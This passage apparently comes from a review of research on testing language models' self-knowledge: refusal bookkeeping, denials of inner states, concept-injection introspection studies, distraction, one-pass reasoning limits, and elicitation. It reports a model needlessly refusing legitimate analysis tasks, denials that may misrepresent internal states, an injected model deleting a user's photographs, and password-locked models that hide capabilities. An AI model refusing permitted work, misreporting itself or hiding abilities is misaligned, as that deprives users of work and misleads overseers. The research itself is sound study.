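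When the system prompt was only "Answer the user's request," Astra declined 17 of 21 of these tasks. It argued, for example, that nobody can call a group's risk distorted without a reference to compare it with. Liu and Yang agree that this is mathematically correct, but Astra could have chosen a reasonable reference and continued. They then replaced the system prompt with a paragraph telling Astra that it had only one reply and that, wherever the request left something open, it should choose the most defensible option, state its choice and finish the task. With the same task prompts, Astra declined none of 24 runs. On the basic version of the search, it went from declining all three runs to finding the distorted group in two out of three. Anyone who had scored the refusals as errors would have recorded zero out of three and might have concluded that Astra couldn't do the task.

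The new instruction also led to errors. Liu and Yang asked Astra to raise one group's predicted risk by exactly 1.6 on the log-odds scale and leave everyone else's alone. Astra instead added 0.8 for every patient, which minimizes the largest single error. When the prompt supplied a reference, Astra falsely reported a distorted group in a healthy network in all three runs, whereas under the old instruction it had done so in two and declined in the third. Liu and Yang recommend counting refusals separately from wrong answers and trying any new instruction on cases where there is nothing to find. They ran most conditions only three times, but a change from 17 refusals in 21 runs to none in 24 is too large to be chance.

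The French test needs the same bookkeeping. Suppose company X trained three models, and each gets 100 items, half of which name company X.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals on the 50 items that name company X | 30 | 50 | 0 |
| Refusals on the 50 other items | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct answers out of 100 | 36 | 50 | 50 |
| Correct answers as a share of items answered | 90% | 100% | 50% |

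Model A has the lowest score if refusals count as errors, but it is right nine times out of ten when it answers, so it very probably has the fact. Model C shows no sign of it. Model B's 100% is weak evidence, because a model that always answered in English would also get the other 50 items right. Its refusals are stronger evidence, because a model that didn't know who trained it would have no obvious reason to refuse only when the instruction names company X. Model B might still be refusing because the name itself is sensitive, which the tester can check by asking about the company that trained the robot in a story.

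### How often models deny having an inner life

Denials are harder to classify than refusals because some may be true. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) measured how often 115 models deny having preferences or experiences. In each of 4,595 conversations, DeTure asked the model which creative writing prompt it would choose purely for its own enjoyment, had it write the piece, and then asked what its thinking had been like. Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of conversations and having experiences in 18.0%. Those that denied preferences at the start later denied experience 52% to 63% of the time, compared with 10% to 16% for the rest.

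Models varied widely around these averages. Of the 115 models, 84 denied having preferences in at most a quarter of their conversations and denied having experiences in at most a quarter. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family denied both 82% to 95% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 denied having preferences in only 5% of conversations but denied having experiences in 85%, so a tester who asked about only one would misjudge how readily it makes such denials. Models' self-reports also change with the preceding text. Van Duijn and colleagues cite an experiment in which anxiety-inducing prompts raised models' scores on anxiety questionnaires, and relaxing prompts partly reversed the rise.

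DeTure, an independent researcher who is openly arguing a case, concludes that a model trained to misrepresent its own states can't be trusted to report accurately on anything else. The data show that models often give denials, but not that the denials are false. A model that names a writing prompt may have a preference or may just be doing what the user asked, and nobody has an independent record of a model's experiences to check the denials against. *Don't Ask* (2026) describes a study in which Kaiser and Enderby found that models deny being sentient, and that classifiers reading the models' internal activity gave no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful.

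### Concept injection

Researchers can get around the missing record by creating a fact about the model. As the model reads, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. In concept injection, researchers add a concept's internal representation to these numbers and ask the model whether it notices the change.

To find the representation of "bread", they can record the activations at one layer when the prompt is "Tell me about bread", then subtract the average for the same request about 100 unrelated words. The difference is a list of numbers, or vector, v. While the model reads a new prompt, the researchers change its activations h at that layer to

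h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength of the injection. The prompt explains that the researchers may have injected a "thought" and asks whether the model detects one and what it is about. In the control trials they add nothing. The words are the same in both kinds of trial, so only its activations can tell the model which kind it is in.

The detection rate is the share of injection trials in which the model reports noticing something. The false positive rate is how often it gives the same report when there is nothing to detect. A model that reports noticing something 40% of the time in both kinds of trial hasn't detected anything.

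*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tried this on Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best performers, detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time at the most effective layer and strength. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part, and versions built from the same pretrained models but trained to avoid refusals did better. Lindsey takes this as a sign that post-training affects how much of an underlying ability shows.

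Lindsey also built a behavioral test with the same method. The researchers inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the conversation as if the model had written it. Claude Opus 4.1 normally disowned the word as an accident. When they also injected the concept of bread into the activations before the word, the model accepted the word as intended. The model was using its earlier internal state to judge whether it had meant to write the word. Lindsey stresses that failures remain the norm. *Who Put the I in AI* (2026) argues more generally that a report can follow an altered representation without depending on the state it describes.

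### What raises and lowers detection

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues ran a much larger study, mostly on Gemma3-27B, an open-weight Google model with 62 layers. They injected each of 500 concepts in 100 trials, usually at layer 37 with a strength of 4, and another language model judged whether each reply claimed to notice an injected thought. Gemma detected 38% of the injections on average, but it detected garlic every time and never detected 63 of the concepts, including silk and mirrors. In one reply to an injection of "mirrors", it denied detecting anything and then mentioned the limits of self-perception, so the injection seems to have influenced its reply despite the denial.

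They tried seven versions of the prompt on Gemma and on the much larger Qwen3-235B. Both models kept a moderate detection rate with no false positives when they were told that injections were rare and that they should be cautious, or when they were allowed to talk about a concept of their choice if they detected nothing. Requiring the answer format "Detection: Yes/No" suppressed detection in Gemma but not in Qwen. This fits Hu and Frank's finding that extra demands lower smaller models' performance more, though comparing two models isn't enough to establish it. When the prompt asked only whether the models noticed anything unusual, without mentioning injections, both detected fewer injections and gave more false positives.

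Gemma detected injected thoughts best as the assistant in an ordinary chat. When the researchers had it answer in the user's role, or removed the roles, it detected fewer injections but still had no false positives. When it wrote the part of an AI character in a dialogue or a story, it claimed to notice thoughts that nobody had injected, so a persona can produce false admissions as well as false denials.

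The base version of Gemma couldn't do the task. It reported an injected thought in 42.3% of control trials and in about 40% of injection trials. To see when the ability appears, Macar and colleagues used OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have released copies of the model from each stage of training. The table gives the detection rate minus the false positive rate at one layer and strength.

| Version of OLMo-3.1-32B | Detection rate minus false positive rate |
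|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning (further training on sample replies) | −11.5 points |
| After direct preference optimization (training on pairs of a better and a worse reply) | +9.8 points |
| Supervised version, which Macar and colleagues trained on 5,000 such pairs | +14.4 points |
| Same, but with the better and worse reply randomly swapped | +0.6 points |

This complicates the idea that post-training merely hides what a model knows, because in these models preference training also made "yes" and "no" answers meaningful.

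Macar and colleagues suspected that refusal training had also taught Gemma to deny having thoughts. When they weakened the model's tendency to refuse, its rate of detecting injected concepts at an injection strength of 2 rose from 10.8% to 63.8%. The share of trials in which it detected the injection and named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%, and false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. Weakening refusal also helped in four other open models, though for OLMo the average gain at the same strength was negligible.

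The false positives matter because a model that had simply become readier to say yes would also detect more injections. Signal detection theory separates how well someone can tell two situations apart from how readily they say yes. In its simplest version, the first of these, d′, is the distance between the two rates after converting each to a position z on a standard bell curve:

d′ = z(0.638) − z(0.073) = 0.35 + 1.45 = 1.8

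Suppose the original Gemma could tell the trials apart equally well but needed much stronger evidence before it said yes. With a threshold so high that it detected only 10.8% of injections, it would give a false positive in about one of every 850 control trials, so a tester could easily see none. The results are therefore consistent with Gemma being able to tell the trials apart all along but rarely reporting it. They don't prove this, because Macar and colleagues also saw signs that weakening refusal might let Gemma use evidence that it normally doesn't.

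Another of their experiments tests denial more directly. They trained five models further on about 1,000 pairs of replies. In two of the sets, the model claimed in the better reply to have internal states, or something that plays the same role, and gave a stock denial in the worse one. Training on these two sets raised detection most consistently and kept false positives near zero. Rewarding emotional language produced many false positives, and rewarding tentative language had no effect, so a change in tone is less likely to explain the improvement.

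Researchers found features, or patterns of activity, inside Gemma that push it toward answering "No" by default. An injection activates other features that switch these off. When the researchers held the "No" features at their normal level during injections, detection of the injections fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The mechanism was much weaker in the base model, but it remained when they weakened the model's tendency to refuse. So a false "no" can come from a default that isn't itself a refusal.

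Macar and colleagues trained one fixed vector that they added to Gemma's activations in every trial. The training examples covered 400 concepts, and the target reply either named the injected word or said there was no injected thought. On 100 concepts not used in training, detection rose by 74.7 percentage points and the rate of both detecting and correctly naming the concept rose by 54.7 points, with no false positives. The vector also helped when they injected the concept at a later layer than the vector, and it didn't change which layers mattered most. They infer that it mostly amplified an ability Gemma already had, but because they trained it on the task itself, it's hard to tell whether the training added a new ability instead.

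### A signal that fades before the answer

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, looked inside a model for a signal that doesn't appear in its answers. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers, only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation. They removed the injection before asking about it, so the model could detect it only through stored results of its earlier processing. They read the probability of "yes" directly instead of collecting replies.

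When the researchers simply described the experiment and asked the model about it, an injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. Based on those rounded figures, a tester would need to sample about 30,000 replies with an injection and 30,000 without to detect the difference reliably. The researchers also used the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into word probabilities as if it were the last layer. The signal emerged around layer 48 and was strongest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection. The signal then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

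The researchers then added a document to the prompt. It rejected claims that the model can't introspect, explained how the model's earlier computations remain available to it, and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9%, with 0.8% false positives. Averaged over injection and control trials, accuracy was about 70%. With other documents of similar length, including one about growing vegetables on a balcony, accuracy was at most 57%.

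An explanatory document isn't always the best prompt. When asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", Qwen was 68% accurate with no document and 84% accurate with meaningless Latin filler. The explanatory document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, because the model then said yes in 97% of control trials. Telling a model that it can introspect may only make it more likely to claim that it does.

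Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked questions that had nothing to do with injection. Injections hardly changed the answers to easy questions, such as whether humans need oxygen. On questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, injections moved the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 points, so part of the effect may be a general increase in uncertainty. But the model could often identify which of nine concepts they had injected, which uncertainty alone wouldn't explain.

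Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offer three explanations for the fading signal but test none of them. Training on human feedback may have taught the model that claiming unusual abilities is penalized. The text it learned from before post-training may contain so few AI systems noticing their own states that "yes" is an unlikely continuation. Or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model falls back on a cautious "no". Only under the first explanation is the "no" a trained denial. Comparing the base model with the post-trained one would help separate the explanations, and the results from Gemma favor the first, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues haven't checked whether Qwen has the same "No" features.

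### Is a readable signal something the model knows?

A model may not be withholding a fact just because researchers can find the fact in its activations but not in its answers. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) give reasons for caution in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They showed versions of OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered the model's activations on one of them, and asked it which one. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to pick out the same sentence. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

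| Version of the model | Layer of the injection | Probe's accuracy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens of training | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

None of these versions had gone through post-training, so refusal training and trained denials can't explain the gaps between the probe's results and the model's. A probe could identify the altered sentence 37.2% of the time even in an untrained network with random weights, and few people would say that such a network knows which sentence was altered. The probe also learned from hundreds of labeled examples, while the model had none.

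The released base model's score of 89.6% also limits the conclusion that base models lack this kind of ability. Macar and colleagues asked base models whether an injection had happened, while Rubin and colleagues asked where. Performance on the second question depended heavily on the layer, so testing only layer 6 would have seriously underestimated the model.

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, tested whether a model reports an internal state once it no longer gives the stock denial of feelings. Earlier researchers had associated a direction in the activations of open-weight models with pain. Ferrara injected this direction into Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B during neutral tasks, then asked the models to choose between pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing. Qwen2.5-32B never chose pain in 2,880 trials. Yet a probe could tell pain from sadness with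 98% to 100% accuracy, and the injection changed the model's behavior. When it had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with pain injection and 16% to 29% with sadness injection.

Ferrara also tested versions of the Qwen models that the earlier researchers had trained not to give the stock reply that an AI doesn't feel. These versions still didn't name pain, and their answers shifted toward "a non-emotional push" with or without an injection. Removing the trained denial wasn't enough to make these models report accurately.

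The label "pain" may be part of the problem. With the injection, the models continued the phrase "I feel" by writing about guilt and worthlessness, and none of the 160 completions across all conditions mentioned physical pain. A model that didn't choose "pain" could therefore have been right. But this doesn't explain why the ordinary version of Qwen2.5-32B reported no change all 17,640 times.

Models that report injections, which are temporary changes to their activations, show a narrow kind of self-knowledge. A model learns its developer's name from text in its training data or prompt. Lindsey notes that a model can also correctly call itself a transformer-based language model because training taught it to, without examining its internals. A model could therefore detect an injected thought about garlic without knowing who trained it, or name its developer without ever noticing an injection.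 Gemma's rise from 10.8% to 63.8% is a good reason to look for a trained denial when a model answers the French test in English, but it doesn't show how often a denial is the cause.

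## Can distraction or too little reasoning cause the failure?

A model can know who trained it, read the French instruction correctly and have no trained habit that blocks the answer, yet reply in English. The instruction may be on page 30 of a contract the user pasted in, or the model may have to pick a language before it has a chance to reason.

### Irrelevant text

At each layer, a language model's attention heads update its representation of a token by mixing in information from the tokens before it. Each head gives those tokens weights that add up to one, so the more weight it gives to an irrelevant paragraph, the less it can give to the instruction.

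In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) made many versions of each of 100 grade-school math problems by adding an irrelevant sentence. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The added sentence compares the ages of Claire's father and Jessica twenty years ago. The answer is 24 with or without it. With one worked example in the prompt, OpenAI's Codex model solved 95% of the original problems but only 72% of the altered ones. Even with the best of four ways of prompting, the model got every version right for only 18 problems.

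Most of these failures didn't reflect a missing ability. When Shi and colleagues sampled 20 solutions to each problem with an irrelevant sentence added, at least one was right for 99.7% of the problems. Telling the model it could ignore irrelevant information raised its accuracy from 72% to 78%. Accuracy was lower when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem (63%) than when it was on another topic (81%).

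Irrelevant text can disrupt both a model's choice of reasoning path and its arithmetic. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found this in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, using math problems built from graphs so that they could control exactly where each distractor went. Extra text can also help. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words like "love" and "football", but its top answers shifted to Spanish when a sentence about Russia and Russian came first. Context on an irrelevant topic instead slightly lowered the score of the right word. In a self-knowledge test, then, a pasted article about AI companies might help a model name its own developer or lead it to name a rival.

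Newer models that write reasoning tokens are still easy to distract. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, gave seven of them 11 benchmarks with long distractors placed before the question, mostly of more than 12,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 77.8 without distractors, 70.8 with random documents, 62.5 with somebody else's chat history and 48.0 with text that looked relevant but wasn't. Repeated attempts didn't make up for the distractors as they had in 2023. The scores fell even though, on most of the benchmarks, a question counted as solved if at least one of several attempts, usually eight, was right.

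Lee and colleagues report drops of up to 80%, but they averaged scores with the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can drag down. The model with the 80% drop, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, fell from 10.2 to 0.8 on one customer-service benchmark. With an ordinary average of the same 11 scores, its drop is about 45%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on "Self-Awareness", one of the 11 benchmarks, fell from 97.9 to 76.3 when a random chat history came first. Lee and colleagues use this benchmark to detect potentially harmful behavior, not to test whether a model knows facts about itself, and a high score means that the model gave the answers they consider aligned. The drop shows that an unrelated conversation can change what a model says about itself, but not that the model stopped knowing what it is.

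They also examined attention directly in a small Qwen model solving simple arithmetic problems with misleading text added. The model put much more attention on the misleading text when its answer was wrong. That fits the idea of competition, although a model that is already failing for another reason may also attend to the wrong text.

Irrelevant material in a prompt may cause a model to fail even when it has found the relevant information. *Back to the Question* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images, and added up to five irrelevant images to the prompt. Average accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points with one extra image and by 13.3 points with five. Some errors remained even when the model had picked out the right image, and they disappeared when the researchers removed the other images. If text works the same way, a model that can quote the French instruction back to the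 tester may still have failed to follow it because of the contract around it.

### Answering in one pass

A model that answers immediately has only one pass through its layers, and a question that needs several inferences in a row can require more layers than that pass provides. Each reasoning token adds another pass.

*ImplicitHop* (2026) measured the limit on three open-weight model families, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, with reasoning switched off. Each question required a chain of facts, where each fact leads to the next. When the prompt contained the facts, mixed in with 16 decoy chains, the models combined up to three correctly at least 94% of the time. When they had to recall the facts from memory, they combined two correctly 37% to 64% of the time and four or more at most 12% of the time, even though they could recall each fact separately.

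*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews earlier work on this gap. The gap seems to arise partly because a model can retrieve the connecting fact in its early layers but often doesn't use it in later ones.

The French test resembles a two-step question answered from memory, and it would be easy to make it much harder by accident. For example, to follow the instruction "If the capital of your developer's home country is on the Thames, answer in French," the model has to recall its developer, the developer's country, that country's capital and the river there. A model that can name its developer every time could easily fail this so often that it seems not to know who developed it. It might pass if it could write out the four steps, or if the prompt named the developer.

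### A game about knowing what you don't know

These studies concern arithmetic and general knowledge. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested self-knowledge, specifically whether the model realizes that it doesn't know something. In his text game, four players watch objects move between containers in a room. The model is player A, B is its teammate, and C and D are opponents. Players in the room see everything that happens there, while players outside learn only who enters or leaves.

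In each round, the game names a player who will have to say what is in one of the containers. A correct answer earns that player's team one point. Before the answer, the model can ask another player about a container or tell another player what a container holds, and either action loses its team half a point. It can also pass, which loses nothing. The scenarios cover four conditions, and a model that always takes the same plausible action scores 50% in each condition.

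| Condition | Situations the model has to tell apart | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | The model saw the final contents, or it left while others were still in the room | Pass, or ask the teammate |
| Teammate's knowledge | The teammate saw the final contents, or someone changed them while the teammate was out | Pass, or tell the teammate |
| True or false belief | The teammate has left with a belief that is still right, or with one that is now wrong | Pass, or tell the teammate |
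| Teammate or opponent | Sharing information would help its own team, or only the opponents | Ask or tell, or else pass (lying to an opponent also counts) |

A typical self-knowledge scenario is very short. C puts an apple in the box, the model's player leaves the room, and some time passes. Then the game announces that it will ask the model what is in the box. The others could have moved the apple, so the right action is to ask B.

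Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 by seven providers, some of them both with and without reasoning. He showed each of 26 scenarios to every model 10 times, changing the objects and containers. Ten people also played each scenario once. He recruited them from online groups for people interested in AI alignment and doesn't claim they represent the general population. They did well in all four conditions, which shows the scenarios are clear enough to solve.

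Without reasoning, models older than GPT-5 were at chance in every condition. The newest models matched the human participants at tracking what a teammate knew, but no model did notably better than chance on self-knowledge, and more capable or more recent models did no better than the rest. With reasoning, several recent models reached human level on self-knowledge too. In the apple scenario, for example, GPT-5 chose to pass without reasoning, but with reasoning it worked out that the players still in the room could have moved things, and asked B.

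### More events and more beliefs

Ackerman also checked whether longer stories hurt performance. He lengthened some scenarios with events that didn't change what anyone knew or believed, and others with events that did. For example, someone moves an object while the teammate is outside, which makes the teammate's belief false, and then moves it back, which makes the belief true again.

When models answered without reasoning, extra events had small and inconsistent effects. In the teammate's-knowledge condition, average accuracy across 22 models was 68.1% on the basic scenarios and 70.2% on a set with more events. Extra changes of belief lowered accuracy, which suggests the models that succeeded were tracking beliefs and could follow only a limited number of changes in one pass.

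The result doesn't contradict the studies of distraction, because Ackerman added a few short sentences in the style of the game, while Lee and colleagues added thousands of tokens, some designed to mislead. It is also weak evidence about self-knowledge, because models that already score at chance have little room to get worse.

### What the two controls show

Ackerman ran two further experiments on the more capable models, without reasoning. In one, a supplied-fact control, he replaced the story with a list of what each player knew and kept the rules, actions and costs the same. In the other, he kept the story but asked the model a direct yes-or-no question, "Do you know for certain what the box currently contains?" The table gives accuracy on self-knowledge only.

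| Model, without reasoning | Game | Game with knowledge listed | Direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-chat | 50.0% | 100% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.0% | 100% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.0% | 100% | left out |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 100% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 100% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 60.0% | 43.3% | 74.2% |
| Average of these models | 53.2% | 91.9% | 61.5% |
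| Average of the seven weakest models | 39.3% | 48.9% | 73.8% |

Ackerman left Claude Sonnet 4.5 out of the last column because it didn't keep to one-word answers. Five of the scores in the game are exactly 50.0%, which is what a model gets if it passes every time.

The list raised the average from 53.2% to 91.9%, and six of the seven capable models got everything right, so those six understood the rules and the answer format and were willing to give something up for information. When asked directly whether the teammate knew the contents, the models were right 95.0% of the time, but when asked the same about themselves, they were right only 61.5% of the time. If they had known that they were ignorant and failed to act on it, they would have done well on the direct question. GPT-5.2-chat and the two Claude models that answered that question had trouble working out that they didn't know the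 contents.

Some models failed for a different reason, which is hidden in the averages. Gemini 3 Flash scored the same 50.0% in the game as Claude Opus 4.6, but it was right 77.5% of the time when asked directly, so it often recognized its ignorance and still passed. The seven weakest models did worse than chance in the game but scored 73.8% on the direct question. For most of them, listing what everyone knew didn't help consistently. They seem to have struggled to turn knowledge of any kind into the right action. Someone who ran only the game would have concluded that all these models lack the same self-knowledge.

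The direct question also required an immediate one-word answer, so a wrong answer shows only that the model couldn't tell, without reasoning first, that it didn't know. GPT-5 could tell when it was allowed to reason.

The self and teammate conditions differ in more than whose knowledge is being tested. When the teammate is ignorant in the teammate's-knowledge condition, the story describes the change that the teammate missed, but when the model is ignorant, the story describes no change, and the model has to imagine that one could have happened. This difference may explain part of the gap between 95.0% and 61.5%. A fairer comparison would have the model and the teammate leave the room together, and ask about each of them.

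Besides supplying facts, the list may also have worked almost as an instruction to be careful. For a player who left, it states what the container held at that point and adds that things can happen while the player is outside.

### The price of asking

Passing can be sensible even for a model that knows it doesn't know what is in the box. Let p be the chance that the box still holds what the model last saw there. If the model passes and gives that answer, it earns p points on average. If it asks B and B answers honestly, it gains one point for the correct answer and loses half a point for asking, for a total of 0.5. So asking is worthwhile only when p is below 0.5. A model that thinks there is a 70% chance that nobody touched the box should pass.

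DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, seems to have thought along these lines. In one trace that Ackerman prints, it writes that it can't be certain the brick is still in the bag and that B could tell it. It compares a gain of 1 for passing and being right with a gain of 0.5 for asking, decides that the brick is probably still there, and passes. The scoring counts this as a failure of self-knowledge, although the model acknowledges its ignorance several times in the trace.

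The point penalty for asking doesn't explain the whole result. The direct question carried no penalty, yet the strongest models did no better than chance on it. Six models also asked despite the penalty when the list spelled out the situation, although the reminder that things can happen may have lowered their estimate of p. Ackerman says he chose the point values arbitrarily. If the penalty were a tenth of a point, a model should ask whenever it is less than 90% sure, and the penalty could explain far fewer passes.

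### Is the game simply too complex?

Ackerman gives six reasons for rejecting the explanation that the game is too complex or unclear.

1. Extra events did not impair the models without reasoning.
2. Some models succeeded at most of the tasks.
3. Some models with reasoning succeeded at all of them.
4. The human players succeeded at all of them.
5. Capable models without reasoning did about as well as people when the prompt listed what each player knew.
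6. Those models answered direct questions about the scenarios almost perfectly, unless the questions were about themselves.

Together, this evidence makes it unlikely that the instructions confused the capable models. The list is the best evidence because it left the rules and costs unchanged. It doesn't rule out confusion in the weaker models, since most of them gained little from it and DeepSeek V3.1 did worse with it. But the weakest models answered a basic comprehension question correctly in at least 175 of 180 trials, so poor reading isn't the obvious explanation for their failures either.

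"Too complex" can also mean that the game requires more steps than a model can do in one pass, and several of the reasons don't rule that out. People could reread the rules and take their time, so their success is better compared with that of models that reason. Those models succeeded with the same story and rules and only more room to reason, which supports this explanation. Extra events did not hurt the models, but this shows only that they could handle more text, not more inference. Extra changes of belief did hurt them. Ackerman himself thinks the listed states helped because they spared the models an inference they would otherwise have had to make in a single pass.

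### When reasoning helps and when it hurts

Reasoning models often copied out the facts and rules of the game and went through what each player knew, which in effect produced the list from the control experiment. Researchers therefore have good reason to let a model reason before concluding that it lacks a fact about itself. But reasoning also gives a model more chances to go wrong. Extra events affected the models that reasoned, and their reasoning sometimes confused them.

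Lee and colleagues found something similar with misleading text. They collected five answers to each question and sorted them by length. Without distractors, longer answers were more accurate on some benchmarks and less accurate on others. With misleading text in the prompt, longer answers were less accurate on all the benchmarks they checked. The extra length may not cause the errors, since a confused model may write more. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) tested models on images. The versions trained to reason mentioned distractors more often than their base models did, and more often did so in answers that the distractor had made wrong.

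The way a model refers to itself may matter too. In Ackerman's game, self-knowledge scores were worse when the reasoning called the player "you" and better when it used "I". Very heavy use of "I" didn't help, because it came from models insisting that they knew things. Ackerman didn't manipulate the pronouns, so this is only a correlation.

### From a player's ignorance to a model's confidence

The self-fact in this game is player A's ignorance, which follows from the story, so the model doesn't have to retrieve anything about itself from its weights. Passing or failing therefore doesn't show whether a model knows who trained it. The closest real situation is probably a model having to realize that the news may have changed since its training ended, although nobody has shown that the two abilities are correlated.

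In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) had earlier tested something closer to a fact about the model itself, its likelihood of getting a question right. Metacognition is the ability to monitor and control one's own internal states. Ackerman tested models' behavior instead of trusting their descriptions of their own states, because models are trained on so much human writing about self-reflection.

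In Ackerman's Delegate Game, the model first sees 50 earlier questions, with its own answers and a record of how often its teammate was right. It then answers each new question or hands it to the teammate, aiming for as many correct team answers as possible. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should keep the questions it is likely to get right and hand over the others. Ackerman had already given the model the same questions in a plain test, so he knew which ones it tended to get right. He used 447 science questions and 500 factual ones, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version.

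A model could also do well by handing over any question that looks hard for people. Ackerman therefore calculated the partial correlation between being right in the plain test and choosing to answer in the game. This measures how the two vary together when other factors are held constant, here including the question's topic and length and, for some models, the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would get it right. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the partial correlation never exceeded 0.3, where 1 would be perfect.

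Being right is a crude sign of confidence, because a model can guess correctly or be confidently wrong. Where he could get a model's probabilities, Ackerman also used their entropy, which measures how spread out they are over the possible answers:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

With four options, a model that gives one of them 97% probability and the others 1% each has an entropy of about 0.24 bits, while a model that gives each option 25% has 2 bits. When Ackerman compared entropy with the choice to answer or delegate, the strongest partial correlation was nearly 0.5. Some models were partly using a signal of their own uncertainty to make that choice.

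The models' weak results had causes other than a missing signal. Some models hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate who had been right every time, and OpenAI's models were especially inclined to answer. Ackerman thinks this bias may explain GPT-5's poor results. On the questions models chose to answer in the game, their answers differed from those in the plain test nearly 30% of the time, so their confidence may have differed too. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its teammate ever outscored what the better of the two would have scored alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets.

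Reasoning didn't help on the entropy measure. Models that had reasoned were nearly certain of their final answers, so there was little variation in entropy to compare with their decisions. A low correlation is therefore weak evidence of whether the model was uncertain before it started to reason.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from the plain test again, without its earlier answer. Ackerman tells it, truthfully or not, that the answer was wrong and that it should choose a different one. To do this, it has to work out what it would have said. Because any change to the prompt can change an answer, he also ran a neutral version, which says that the earlier response was lost in transmission. The score is

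(change rate in the game − change rate in the neutral version) / (1 − change rate in the neutral version)

If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game, it scores 0.3 / 0.8, or about 0.38. At best, models changed their answers about half as often as they should have.

A model could also raise its score by choosing at random, picking implausible options or adding noise to its choices, so Ackerman checked for each of these behaviors. Among the models whose probabilities he could read, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed increases on both sets of multiple-choice questions that none of these behaviors could explain. These models often switched to the option that had been their second choice in the plain test.

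Both games probably underestimate what the models know about themselves, because the model has to combine that knowledge with a judgment about the teammate or with an unusual instruction. Grok 3 tended to delegate, but it sometimes added the answer it would have given. On the short factual questions, these answers often matched its answers in the plain test, yet it failed to change its answers more often on those questions in the Second Chance Game.

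## Do examples and fine-tuning reveal knowledge or create it?

In Ackerman's games, models had to use what they knew about themselves while following rules they had only just read. A tester who suspects that the rules caused the failure can teach them first, either with few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples in the prompt before the test item, or with fine-tuning, which trains the finished model further on chosen examples. Either method can make a failing model pass, but the model may also learn who trained it from examples of the French test, and then its new score doesn't show what it knew before.

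| Remedy | What it supplies | What it may leak | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | The answer format and the step from fact to action | The fact itself, or a pattern in the questions that gives the answer away | Give the same examples to a model that another company trained |
| Fine-tuning | The same, plus practice and willingness to answer | The fact, or a skill the model never had | Test on facts that the training left out, and train a second model on the same examples |
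| Several framings of the test | A chance to get past one bad wording | A lucky score, if the tester keeps only the best framing | Choose the framing on one set of items and score it on another |

### What solved examples give away

If the tester puts two solved items before the French test, one naming company X with a French reply and one naming company Y with an English reply, any model can pass by copying the pattern. Leaving company X out of the examples may not be enough. If the remaining examples show English replies for every other well-known company, the model can find the answer by elimination.

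Safer examples use facts unrelated to the model, such as "If Paris is the capital of France, answer in French", and include equal numbers of true and false conditions. They show the model that it should check the condition and that a French reply is acceptable, but not that the next condition will be about the model itself. A model that still fails may therefore have the relevant fact about itself without connecting it to the task.

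Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't in effect provide the capability. Asking a model to translate French words as a professional translator would is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary isn't. For a fact about the model itself, such as its developer's name, a single word in the prompt can provide the whole answer.

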